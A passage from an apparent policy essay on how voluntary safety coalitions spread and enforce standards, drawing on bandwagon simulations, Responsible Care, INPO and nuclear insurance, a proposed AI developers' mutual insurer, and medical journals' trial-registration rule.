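The 1993 simulations had similar results. Any practice with ambiguous returns could spread this way, and most organisations in a group might adopt it even when most of them expected to lose. Small differences between groups strongly affected whether a bandwagon started, how far it spread and how many organisations kept the practice afterwards.

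Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's 1999 simulations show how much adoption can depend on the spread of organisations' estimates of their returns. They gave 20 organisations an average expected loss of 1 from adopting, varied how widely the estimates differed, and ran each setting 500 times. With ambiguity at 0.2, no bandwagon started while the standard deviation of the estimates was below about 0.4, because hardly anyone expected a profit, so nobody went first. Slightly wider differences produced many adoptions. Above about 1.0, adoption declined again because the next organisation in line was often too pessimistic for the existing adopters to persuade.

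They then held the differences at a middling level and varied the ambiguity. At 0.05 or below, adoption stayed low whoever went first. In the middle range, bandwagons that began with well-regarded organisations spread further. Above a threshold of 0.4 to 0.6, which depended on who went first, bandwagons spread with nearly any first adopters. In the simulations, news of earlier adopters' real losses also reached the other organisations after a delay. At moderate ambiguity this news could stop a bandwagon, but the later it came, the more organisations had already joined. At high ambiguity the news did not stop the bandwagon.

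The 1999 model does not allow organisations to drop a practice. Suppose, however, that the ten companies above can leave freely and apply the same rule to staying as to joining. All ten have joined with A at 0.95, and experience then makes the returns clearer, so A falls to 0.8. The tenth company now faces a pressure of 7.2 from its nine fellow members, which is less than its loss of 8.5, so it leaves. Others follow until three members remain. A coalition that grew because companies could not judge its standard may therefore shrink once experience makes the standard easier to judge, unless that experience also shows it to be worth more than they had thought.

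AI safety standards seem well suited to bandwagons, because a developer can rarely tell how much an extra test reduces the chance of a disaster. But the model does not show that real organisations behave this way. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson point to quality circles, groups of employees who meet to solve problems at work. These spread widely through American firms in the 1980s, although their value was doubtful at best.

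### Whose adoption others copy

Terlaak and King had much better evidence on actual adoption. They followed 13,710 American manufacturing facilities in 178 industries between 1988 and 2000, and 3,112 of them certified to ISO 9000 in that time. Contrary to most earlier research, they expected small adopters to influence others more than large ones did, because certification costs small firms more relative to their sales. In petrochemicals it cost about $9 per $1,000 of sales for firms selling less than $25 million a year, and $1 for those selling between $25 million and $100 million. A larger firm that sees a small one certify can therefore infer that certification would probably be profitable for it too, while a small firm learns little from a large one's certification about whether it could afford its own.

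The data supported them. If a smaller facility was among the first in its industry to certify, an otherwise average facility's chance of certifying in a given year rose from 0.23 percent to 0.45 percent. Larger first adopters had a weaker effect. Small adopters had less influence on facilities that belonged to large corporations, which have other ways of finding out what a practice is worth, as expected if the facilities were looking for information.

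The fears mattered as well as pressure from buyers. Facilities were more likely to certify if their trade association spent more per member, or if certification was especially common among facilities of their own size. But the overall share of certified facilities in an industry had no clear effect in most versions of the analysis once Terlaak and King allowed for lasting differences between industries. This counts against the simplest bandwagon theory, in which facilities certify just because many others have.

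ISO 9000 was respectable from the start because ISO issued it, so a famous adopter could add little to its standing. A new coalition's standard has no such backing and may need well-known organisations to adopt it first. It may also need a small developer to adopt the expensive parts, because a large company will find it harder to claim that a safety test is unaffordable when a competitor a tenth of its size already runs it.

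### When almost everyone is a member

Membership can also lose value as it spreads. The United Nations Global Compact, which began in 2000, asks companies to commit to shared principles on issues like human rights. Joining once helped a company stand out. Today the members include some poor performers, and critics doubt that membership means much, yet the Compact keeps growing. Elliott and Ko tried to explain why in *My Club Runneth Over*.

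They start from the economics of clubs. If a club creates a total benefit A (a different quantity from the ambiguity above) and costs T to run, a company in a club of N members gets:

A/N^r − T/N

The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much members reduce one another's benefit. Suppose A is 10, T is 20 and r is 0.5. With four members, each gets nothing, because its benefit of 5 equals its share of the costs. With 16, each gets 1.25, the highest value possible. With 100, each member's share of the costs is very low, but membership no longer distinguishes anyone, and each gets 0.8. A company that must also spend 1 on its own compliance would join the club of 16 but not the club of 100.

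Elliott and Ko's explanation is that another institution can attach a benefit to membership that does not shrink as the club grows. In April 2019 the rating company S&P launched a stock index of large American companies that met environmental and social criteria, and it relied heavily on the Global Compact in deciding which to include. Funds that follow such an index buy the shares in it. Elliott and Ko compared American companies eligible for the index with companies based elsewhere, before and after the launch. The eligible companies became more likely to join the Compact and stay in it. Something else that year could have made large American companies keener on the Compact, but the timing and the group affected both fit the explanation. In the example, an outside benefit worth 1 would make even the club of 100 attractive again.

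Elliott and Ko also consider conformity as an explanation. If membership becomes a norm, the benefit of belonging stays small at first, rises steeply once enough companies have joined, and then levels off. Early members join partly to look better than their competitors, and late members to avoid looking worse. A coalition that advertises its exclusivity will therefore have to change its pitch as it grows. It can keep both kinds of member interested by offering a higher membership tier for companies that do more.

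### The same fear speeds up releases

The bandwagon model applies equally to harmful practices. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson mention downsizing, which consultants and investors praised before researchers linked it to lower long-term productivity, morale and trust. In AI, the harmful practice could be releasing products before testing is complete. A developer that sees its rivals do this may fear losing customers and looking slow to investors, just as it may fear being the last to sign a safety standard.

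Suppose ten developers must each choose between joining a coalition that delays releases and releasing early. Each coalition member adds 1 to a developer's fear of staying out. Each rival that releases early adds 1.5 to its fear of being slow, because customers notice a new product sooner than they notice that a developer hasn't joined. If five of the other nine have joined and four are releasing early, the fear of staying out is 5 and the fear of being slow is 6, so the developer releases early. If one more joins instead of releasing early, the fears become 6 and 4.5, so the developer joins too.

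Even then, fear is only part of its calculation. Outsiders can also win extra business from the coalition's members, which is what prevented tipping in the earlier ten-developer example. A coalition that relies on fear alone does nothing about that incentive to stay out.

The two pressures conflict only if membership slows a company down. Rules on reporting accidents or protecting models from theft may cause little delay, so a company that fears missing out can accept them and still release quickly. It can also sign a stricter standard and not follow it.

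### Whether frightened members comply

Signing without changing practice is called symbolic adoption. The bandwagon model gives a reason to expect this from members who join out of fear. In the first example, nine of the ten companies expected the practice itself to lose them money and joined because others had. If outsiders can see only who has joined, each of the nine can escape the pressure by signing and save money by not adopting the practice.

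Some standards let organisations claim a connection before they comply. Under LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certification for sustainable buildings, a developer can do this by registering a project and leaving certification until later. In *Voluntary Standards and Ceremonial Adoption*, Bowers and Lee (2023) studied projects that registered but never finished. They found that competition for occupants helped to explain which projects did this, although their correlational data cannot establish the cause. They also warn that symbolic adoption can harm a standard's overall uptake.

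Research on American hospitals gives a less gloomy picture of late joiners. *Customization Or Conformity?* used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for continually improving how an organisation works. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting what had become the standard form. Hospitals that copy the usual programme may miss most of the benefit, but faithful copying is part of what the organiser of a safety coalition wants, because a developer that adapts a test to its own needs may turn it into one it can easily pass. A developer that joins late for the sake of appearances can therefore still follow the text closely, if the text is good and someone checks.

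Shallow compliance also has causes other than outside pressure. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* draws on 65 interviews with managers and employees at eight Spanish firms. When these firms adopted ISO 9000 for show, they were mainly responding to internal circumstances, whereas the usual explanation is that outsiders expect a certificate. Eight firms are too few to show how common this is, but an organiser who recruits only enthusiasts could still end up with members whose staff ignore the standard.

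Defenders of recruiting through fear of missing out can reply that weakly committed members may later be held to what they signed. If a company has publicly promised to test its models, employees, journalists and regulators can compare its conduct with that promise. The coalition can also start with easy requirements and tighten them once leaving has become embarrassing or expensive.

I find no way around the conditions this reply depends on.

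The promise members make has to be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, someone has to be able to check it, and a member has to lose something if expelled. LEED's organisers could set a deadline after which an unfinished project loses its registration, but a coalition can't enforce a vague promise to develop AI responsibly. Members with little commitment may also vote against stricter rules, so a coalition that plans to tighten its standard should say so, and settle who will decide on the changes, before it recruits them.

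Elliott and Ko suggest that an outside benefit, such as a place in a stock index, can let a voluntary club make its rules stricter without losing members. In the club of 100, a company that spends 1 on compliance and gains 1 from the index is 0.8 better off as a member. The coalition could raise the cost of compliance by up to 0.8 before the company had a reason to leave.

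## Chemical makers and nuclear operators after major accidents

The American chemical and nuclear industries each formed a safety coalition after one company's accident turned the public against the whole industry. Nuclear operators founded theirs in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Chemical makers followed ten years later, in response to the Bhopal disaster. The coalitions differed mainly in what a member risked by making little effort. A nuclear operator could lose its insurance, its top executives and eventually its permission to run the plant, while a chemical company could expect little more than an offer of help.

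### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and by 2000 the industry had versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted it in 1989.

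*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains why American chemical companies acted together. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Except for those living within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Nash finds the same motive in other American industries, where trade associations have imposed environmental codes only if the public considers the industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

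The CMA made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered areas including preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing with local residents for emergencies. They specified what companies had to organise but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

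Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the CMA's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel members that ignored the codes but had never done so by the time of the study, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

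### Which companies joined

King and Lenox expected two kinds of company to join. A large, well-known chemical company suffers most from the industry's bad reputation, so it may gain from joining even if others free ride. A heavy polluter benefits because membership makes it look like the rest of the industry. If it has an accident and ends up in court, it can argue that it followed accepted practice. When a voluntary programme can't keep out poor performers, the worst of them may be especially keen to join, which economists call adverse selection.

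To test this, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. To measure how well known the companies were, they asked business students which company names or brands they recognised.

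Both predictions held. Members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than similar companies in the same branch.

However, the evidence of adverse selection is weaker than it looks. Many of the 1990 members must have belonged to the CMA before it adopted Responsible Care, so their higher pollution does not show that the programme attracted heavy polluters. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also polluted more than comparable non-members, but so did the companies that left.

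### Pollution and accidents

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that membership in Responsible Care helped. In their company-level analysis, non-members' average annual improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. Members also fell behind when King and Lenox compared each company with others in its branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within the same company over time, a method that depends on the few companies that joined or left. They were therefore more confident that Responsible Care had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it.

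King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside critics' attention to non-members. If so, staying out became uncomfortable, and some companies responded by cutting their pollution without joining.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies. They were concerned that companies expecting difficulty cutting pollution might have joined to get help. A simple comparison would then make the programme look responsible for problems its members already had.

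They addressed this by finding circumstances that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators put pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. The New Jersey regulators have no power over the Louisiana plant, so a change there is more likely to come from membership. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from one of a company's plants to another.

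On average, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounted to roughly four years of progress. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

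Membership does appear to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100. The two estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the reduction.

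The most likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had good reason to follow advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checked.

### What outside certification changed

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that a campaign group critical of Responsible Care tested its openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 members' facilities with nine questions about their policies. The programme required members to make this information public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their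 test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, voted to require members to be certified by independent auditors. Members had to complete the first round between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

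Later studies found little sign of better results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared changes at members' plants after certification began with changes at other plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

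The auditors certified management practices, so a company with an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets could pass even if the targets were weak. For accidents, Li and her co-authors suggested in 2014 that members were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so the programme may not have caused the decline.

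### How INPO put pressure on nuclear operators

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as follow stricter government rules. Two months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit with a board made up mainly of utility chief executives.

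Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the first detailed history of the US nuclear industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident and considers that response a surprising success for self-regulation. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. The title refers to the operators' later realisation that the worst-run plant could ruin the business for everyone.

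The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in its 2011 report as a possible model for offshore drilling. By then 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched staff respond to simulated events. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes. It also matched industry salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

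After the inspection, INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, which the public never learned. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The other executives could offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. At a larger dinner, INPO recognised the plants with the top grade.

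Poor grades also cost utilities money. Utilities insured their plants against damage, decontamination costs and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charged top-rated sites lower premiums. It also required policyholders to be active members of INPO or show equivalent oversight, which made INPO almost impossible to leave even though membership was voluntary. No utility had ever left, and if one had tried, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling its cover.

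Besides the insurer, plants had to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close. INPO met the agency four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. This mattered most at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters.

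INPO's concerns eventually led the NRC to shut the plant. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case convinced the industry that INPO had real power. It also shows the limits of peer pressure, since years of private criticism had not fixed the plant before the NRC stepped in.

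### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

Between the 1980s and 2011, the nuclear industry greatly reduced the number of automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its earlier level. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributes such gains only partly to INPO. Researchers have no good way to measure INPO's share because every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly for this reason.

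A simple comparison of the years before and after 1979 would credit INPO with the effects of everything else that changed. The NRC and the insurers inspected the same plants, utilities standardised their designs and procedures, and staff gained experience. Utilities also wanted to prevent shutdowns because an idle plant earns nothing. A better test would compare plants that narrowly received a poor grade with plants that narrowly avoided one, but outsiders would need the confidential grades to do it.

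The sequence of reports, letters, shutdown and dismissals at Peach Bottom makes it hard to believe that INPO had no influence there, but it does not show how many accidents INPO prevented elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has at times accused INPO of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

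King and Lenox thought INPO's circumstances were unusually favourable. It had fewer companies to deal with, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful utility had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning the NRC.

### Why full membership meant different things

Every operator belonged to INPO, from the best to the worst, so membership did not show how safe a plant was. This did little harm, because the people who could put pressure on an operator knew its INPO grade. Having every operator as a member also meant that INPO inspected the worst-run plants and that no operator could save money by staying out.

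In 1990, the Responsible Care programme included most of the large producers but only about 130 of the some 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's sample. Members owned about a third of the facilities, and other companies could benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without joining. Neither the public nor the association could reliably tell diligent members from idle ones, so membership protected both equally. Recruiting more companies would have reduced free riding by outsiders but not by members.

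The CMA also differed from INPO in representing its industry politically. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found a similar conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote safety standards and lobbied for oil companies. An industry representative told the Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The Commission wanted any INPO-like body for offshore drilling to be independent of the lobby.

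### A proposal for an AI developers' mutual

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could make the companies that train the most capable AI models take more care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, but he reports that it did not fund the research.

Insurance can make a company more or less careful. Suppose a developer would be liable for $50 billion of harm from an accident but has only $10 billion to lose. A precaution costing $200 million a year would reduce the annual chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. That would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, which is well above what the precaution costs. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $100 million, so without insurance the developer would skip the precaution.

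Now suppose an insurer covers the full $50 billion. If it can check that the developer takes the precaution, it can lower the annual premium by $500 million, and the developer gains $300 million by complying. If it can't check, the premium stays the same. The developer then saves nothing by being careful, so its incentive is even weaker than it was without insurance, an effect called moral hazard. Trout mainly argues that insurance reduces harm only when this effect is outweighed by the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as inspections, premiums that reflect each company's risk, conditions on cover and safety research.

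Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to help in frontier AI, because developers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, are racing for market share, and underinvest in safety research. He also expects the founders of young companies to be overconfident, and thinks an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation.

He proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. With no competitors, it would not need to win business by charging risky customers too little, which is one common cause of failure. In a mutual, developers would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to want strict inspections of the others.

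Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention, so he wants a law requiring developers to buy this cover. The law would have to be narrow. It would exclude routine risks, because customers and ordinary liability already give companies more reason to prevent small product failures. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement while still bearing its own risk. Trout says insurance works best if the law makes developers liable without proof of fault, or makes one party responsible for all the harm.

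The nuclear example supports only part of this plan. NEIL could set premiums using grades from an inspectorate with about 400 staff, and an AI mutual would need something similar, perhaps drawing on existing outside audits of developers. The plants that INPO inspected stayed in one place and used a few known designs, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Developers would worry about showing trade secrets to staff on loan from competitors. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised the same concern about copying INPO in the oil industry.

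A mutual could also be too small to cover a major accident. If five developers like the one in the example formed a mutual, a single $50 billion accident would use up everything the five had. The mutual would have to pass some of the risk to other insurers or ask the government to cover the largest losses. Trout warns that companies take less care when they expect a government rescue, so the government would need to charge more for any guarantee as the risk rises.

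## Medical journals and the registration of clinical trials

In 2004, the editors of eleven medical journals set out to change how researchers report clinical trials, which test treatments on people. They announced that they would not publish a trial unless its researchers had entered it in a public register at the start. The editors had no large inspectorate or law to support them, whereas a mutual insurer for AI developers would need a large inspectorate and probably a law to bring in its members. In the space of under five months ending in October 2005, the main register grew by almost three-quarters.

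### Why trials went missing

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the four that went well. Doctors who read those four will think too highly of the drug, however careful each trial was. The eleven journals belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In *Clinical Trial Registration*, the ICMJE statement that announced the rule, the editors accepted part of the blame for this selective publication. Journals and researchers preferred trials that showed a large benefit. They were less interested in trials in which a new treatment did worse than the old one, and least interested in inconclusive ones. Results that threatened someone's financial interests were especially likely to go unpublished.

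A register solves part of this problem. If researchers describe a trial publicly before they know the result, anyone can later see that it took place and ask what happened to it. Ghersi (2007) traces calls for registration back to 1986. A US law of November 1997 made registration compulsory, but only for trials that came under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and tested whether treatments worked against serious or life-threatening conditions. The National Library of Medicine opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000.

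Few organisations outside government used ClinicalTrials.gov much. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 11,025 trials of treatments on the registry in May 2005. US government agencies had registered 8,688 of them and companies 2,064. Universities, foundations and other organisations had registered only 273.

By then two scandals, over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil, had made hidden results a public issue. Both drugs had safety problems that the public had not known about. Zarin, who worked at the library that runs the register, says in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had long wanted registers, but the public did not see why they mattered until the outcry over these drugs.

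### The editors' terms

The eleven journals published their statement simultaneously in September 2004. They included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and smaller national journals from countries such as Croatia, Denmark and Norway. If a trial began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register it by the time the first patient joined. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The rule exempted early trials that only measured a drug's toxicity or how the body processes it.

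Each entry had to describe the treatment, the hypothesis, the planned number of patients, the source of funding and the primary outcome, the main result the trial is designed to measure. The register had to be free to read, open to all researchers and run by a non-profit organisation. According to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004), the American drug industry's association was about to launch its own database. ClinicalTrials.gov was the only register the editors knew of that met their conditions.

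They expected companies to complain about delays and about showing their research plans to competitors, and argued that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. Companies did complain, and in *Update on Trials Registration*, Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) recall "much angst" among researchers and sponsors.

Some companies were already registering trials while revealing little about them, writing "investigational drug" where the register asked for the drug's name. In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in another *Update on Trials Registration*, warned that the journals would treat such entries as inadequate. They also adopted a list of 20 required items drawn up at a World Health Organization meeting. They let each editor decide whether to consider unregistered exploratory trials, such as those investigating the biology of a disease.

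### Why eleven journals were enough

The journals were gatekeepers because they controlled publication, which researchers and drug companies wanted. Blanco, Loder and colleagues explain in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) that exclusion from influential journals can damage a researcher's reputation and career. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish their trials, because doctors and the people who write treatment guidelines read these journals, and a favourable article can help sell a drug.

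The deadline extended the rule's effect well beyond the trials these journals published. Researchers had to register before they knew how the trial would turn out or which journal might take it, and they could not make up for it afterwards. Many researchers hope to publish in *The Lancet*, though most trials never appear there. Suppose an article in a leading journal is worth 200 times the effort of registering. A researcher should then register if the chance of getting into one of those journals is above half a percent.

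Because the journals adopted the rule together, they did not risk losing good articles to one another. If *The Lancet* had adopted the rule alone, a researcher with an important unregistered trial could have gone to *The New England Journal of Medicine* and lost almost nothing. Under the joint rule, researchers could still publish unregistered trials in the many journals outside the group, but those journals carried less prestige.

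Researchers had no reason to wait for one another. A researcher who registered a trial could submit it to the eleven journals even if nobody else had registered anything, so the editors did not need a critical mass of researchers. In the earlier ten-company example, by contrast, a developer gains from signing a safety standard only if enough others sign.

Checking was also easy. An editor could ask for the registration number, look up the entry and compare its date with the date the first patient enrolled. This takes minutes, but it is not foolproof. When Blanco and colleagues re-examined 287 trials that editors at *The BMJ* had flagged as apparently breaking the rule, they could confirm the breach in only 239.

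### The summer of 2005

Zarin and colleagues compared the contents of ClinicalTrials.gov on 20 May and 11 October 2005, four weeks after the second deadline. The number of registered studies, including those that only observed patients, rose from 13,153 to 22,714, and new registrations peaked sharply around 13 September. The number of treatment trials rose from 273 to 4,825 for universities, foundations and similar organisations, from 2,064 to 4,734 for companies, and from 8,688 to 9,796 for government agencies. By October, all 20 of the largest drug companies by US sales were using the register.

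Other pressures were also at work, including the drug scandals and bills before Congress, but they do not explain the peak at the editors' deadline. Neither does the 1997 law, because it did not cover studies outside the FDA's investigational-drug system, and companies went from 77 registered studies outside that system to 1,348. More than half of the trials that universities and similar organisations added that summer took place outside the United States. One American trial of calcium supplements had its first ethical approval in August 2003, but its researchers did not register it until 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline. They explain in *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* that this was when they first learned they could register it.

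Part of the rush was a backlog of old trials. According to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a Japanese register received 112 entries in September 2005 and then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. ClinicalTrials.gov slowed down less. It averaged more than 450 new studies a week between the two dates Zarin and colleagues compared, and was still adding over 200 a week in April 2007, when it held more than 40,000. Nobody knew how many trials were under way worldwide, so nobody could tell from these figures what share of researchers complied.

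The entries also became more informative. The share of company drug trials without a specific drug name fell from 10 to 2 percent. Four companies accounted for all of these vague entries. Merck, the worst of them, left out the name in 120 of 132 trials in May but in only one of 184 in October. GlaxoSmithKline still had vague names in 21 percent of its entries and Pfizer in 11 percent.

Companies were less forthcoming about the primary outcome, an optional field on ClinicalTrials.gov. They left it blank in 24 percent of the trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. In a sample of 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies, only 31 percent specified both what the researchers would measure and when.

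### From journal policy to law

By June 2007 scores of other journals had adopted the rule. The ICMJE then accepted more registers and extended the rule to the early trials it had first exempted, starting with those that enrolled patients from July 2008.

Congress made registration a wider legal duty in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) describes the law as covering drugs and devices that the FDA regulates. Members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject in 2005 amid the same concern about hidden drug risks, so the editors deserve only part of the credit. But the journals' rule probably made the law easier to accept, because every large drug company was already registering trials.

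The law is narrower than the journals' rule, which also covers surgery, behavioural treatments and trials in any country. The law also allows researchers to register up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, so they can obey it and still break the journals' rule.

### Late registration

Researchers who register a trial late may already have seen some of its results, and can choose a primary outcome that makes the treatment look good. Four audits checked how often researchers registered trials on time. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2009) covered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from high-ranking journals. Gopal and colleagues examined ten journals of American specialist societies. Harriman and Patel examined the BMC series of journals in *When are clinical trials registered?* (2016). Nelson, Tse and colleagues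 presented the most recent audit, *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, in 2025.

| Audit | Sample | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* | 323 trials published in 2008 | Registered before the trial ended, with a clear primary outcome | 45.5% |
| Harriman and Patel | 108 trials published in 2013 | Registered before the first patient enrolled | 31% |
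| Gopal and colleagues | 486 trials published from 2010 to 2015 | Registered within 30 days of the first patient | 70% |
| Nelson and colleagues | 100 registered trials published in 2024 | Registered before the trial started | 77% |

The samples and tests differ too much to show a trend. Nelson and colleagues drew their 100 trials from a sample of 434 articles, of which 82.7 percent gave a registration number. If the 100 are typical, about 64 percent of all 434 articles reported a trial registered on time. Nelson and colleagues conclude that little has changed in ten years.

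Gopal and colleagues also found that 89 percent of unregistered trials reported favourable results, compared with 64 percent of registered ones. Late registration was less common when the FDA regulated the treatment, which fits the idea that the law helped. But industry-funded trials were also registered late less often, and companies may have more staff to deal with paperwork.

Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 whose researchers had broken the rule by registering late, in an unaccepted register or not at all. Half of the late registrations came more than 193 days after the first patient enrolled. In total, 155 of the trials were eventually published, nearly all in other journals, and 96 of the 155 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the articles openly disclosed the problem. Because the sample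 includes only trials that broke the rule, it can't show how common violations are, but it does show that researchers who break the rule often face only a delay and have to publish in a different journal.

Many journals, which act as gatekeepers for published research, adopted the ICMJE's recommendations only symbolically. The ICMJE has only 17 member journals, but it used to list journals that said they followed its recommendations, and by 2018 there were more than 2,900. *Shoulder Arthroplasty Trials Are Infrequently Registered* quotes the ICMJE as saying that a place on the list "implies enforcement" of the registration rule, but a journal could get one just by asking. ICMJE (2025) announced that it had stopped keeping the list because many of the journals did not follow the recommendations and it had no way to check them.

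### Outcomes changed after the fact

Registering on time doesn't stop researchers from later reporting a different primary outcome. Suppose researchers registered deaths as the primary outcome, found no difference, and then presented a small improvement in blood pressure as their main result. A reader could discover the switch only by looking up the original registry entry.
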